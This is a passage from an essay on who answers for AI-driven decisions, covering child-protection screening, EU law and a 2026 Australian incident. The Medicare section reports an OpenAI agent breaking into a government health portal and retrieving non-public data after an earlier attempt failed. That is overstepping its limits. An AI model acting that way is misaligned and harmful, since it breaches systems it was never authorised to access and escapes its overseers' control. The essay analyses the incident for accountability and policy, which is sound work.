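If everyone is accountable, the mother may be passed from one office to another. It would help if one organisation had to answer to her first and could then recover some of the cost from the others. The child-protection office seems the obvious choice, since it decided to use the program and to investigate her. The developer should still be held accountable. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt observe that those who market AI as trustworthy often also claim that it is "beyond the control" of its creators once it is sold. They consider this claim an unacceptable attempt to avoid responsibility.

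### Decisions that a person should own

So far the mother has had a complaint because the flag was wrong. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a decision can be unjust because a machine made it, even if human experts agree that it is right. She means decisions that affect people's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty, and thinks respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own them, or bear their "moral weight". She is less concerned with who will be accountable for mistakes than with our responsibility for one another, which she thinks we would feel less if we left such decisions to machines.

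Susienka appeals to the vulnerability that human beings share. When a court decides whether to take a woman's children away, the judge can understand what she stands to lose partly because the judge could lose a child too. Dorsch and Deroy's argument does not address this shared vulnerability, because it concerns only how to tell right scores from wrong ones.

If a program were right in 95 of 100 such cases and judges in 85, requiring a judge to decide would mean ten more wrong decisions, some of which would leave children in danger. Susienka could say that a judge may consult the program and still own her decision. But a judge who always followed the program would add little. To own the decision in a more serious sense, she would have to understand the reasons for it well enough to defend it to the woman, and be willing to reject the program's advice. The argument is also weaker for the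 screener, because opening an investigation is less serious than taking children away.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these duties law for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions to the organisation that uses the system. These must state how accurate the system is, what could foreseeably make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout its life.

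Article 14 would most help the screener who saw 20 per cent, since an order to investigate every flag would be hard to reconcile with it. Article 15 would make it difficult for a developer to defend a figure that was a year out of date. But the accuracy developers must declare can be an average over a whole test set, and these articles do not explicitly require a confidence figure for each case or mention internal signs of doubt. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services but does not name child-protection screening, so lawyers might disagree about whether the Act covers the program at all.

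These duties will also take effect later than planned. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to compensation without fault. It covers products, including software, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume either point if it is likely to be true and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive's preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer could not escape liability just by having its system report low confidence.

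The mother might still get nothing. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not lost wages alone. The developer could also argue that one wrong flag does not make a program defective if its 95 per cent figure is accurate. It might have another defence for strange errors, since manufacturers are generally not liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

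### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows who is expected to answer for an AI system when it does something nobody intended. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The company said its models had taken "actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

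OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the agents' test and training runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

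Parliament questioned OpenAI, rather than the agent, about the Medicare portal breach. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thought it better to warn people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

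Nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen the portal as a target, but the company could still be answerable for giving the agent its task and access without the usual safeguards, even if it could not have predicted the break-in. There may be no responsibility gap, because an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task or access to tools, as the security executive Loris Degioanni told Live Science. The delay in telling Australia was a human decision, so the agent's autonomy does not excuse it.

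It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), experts called for a prosecution. But the federal police told the inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of an investigation therefore does not show that there was no crime.

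On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to report such incidents and that a new regulator will be able to penalise them. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. When the breach happened, companies could choose whether to notify, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome a legal requirement.

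The review also suggested an offence of "failure to prevent", which the government has agreed to consider. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that the model had a guilty mind or that anyone at the company wanted the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But a company that had taken every reasonable step would not be guilty, and people its model harmed would still need another way to get compensation.
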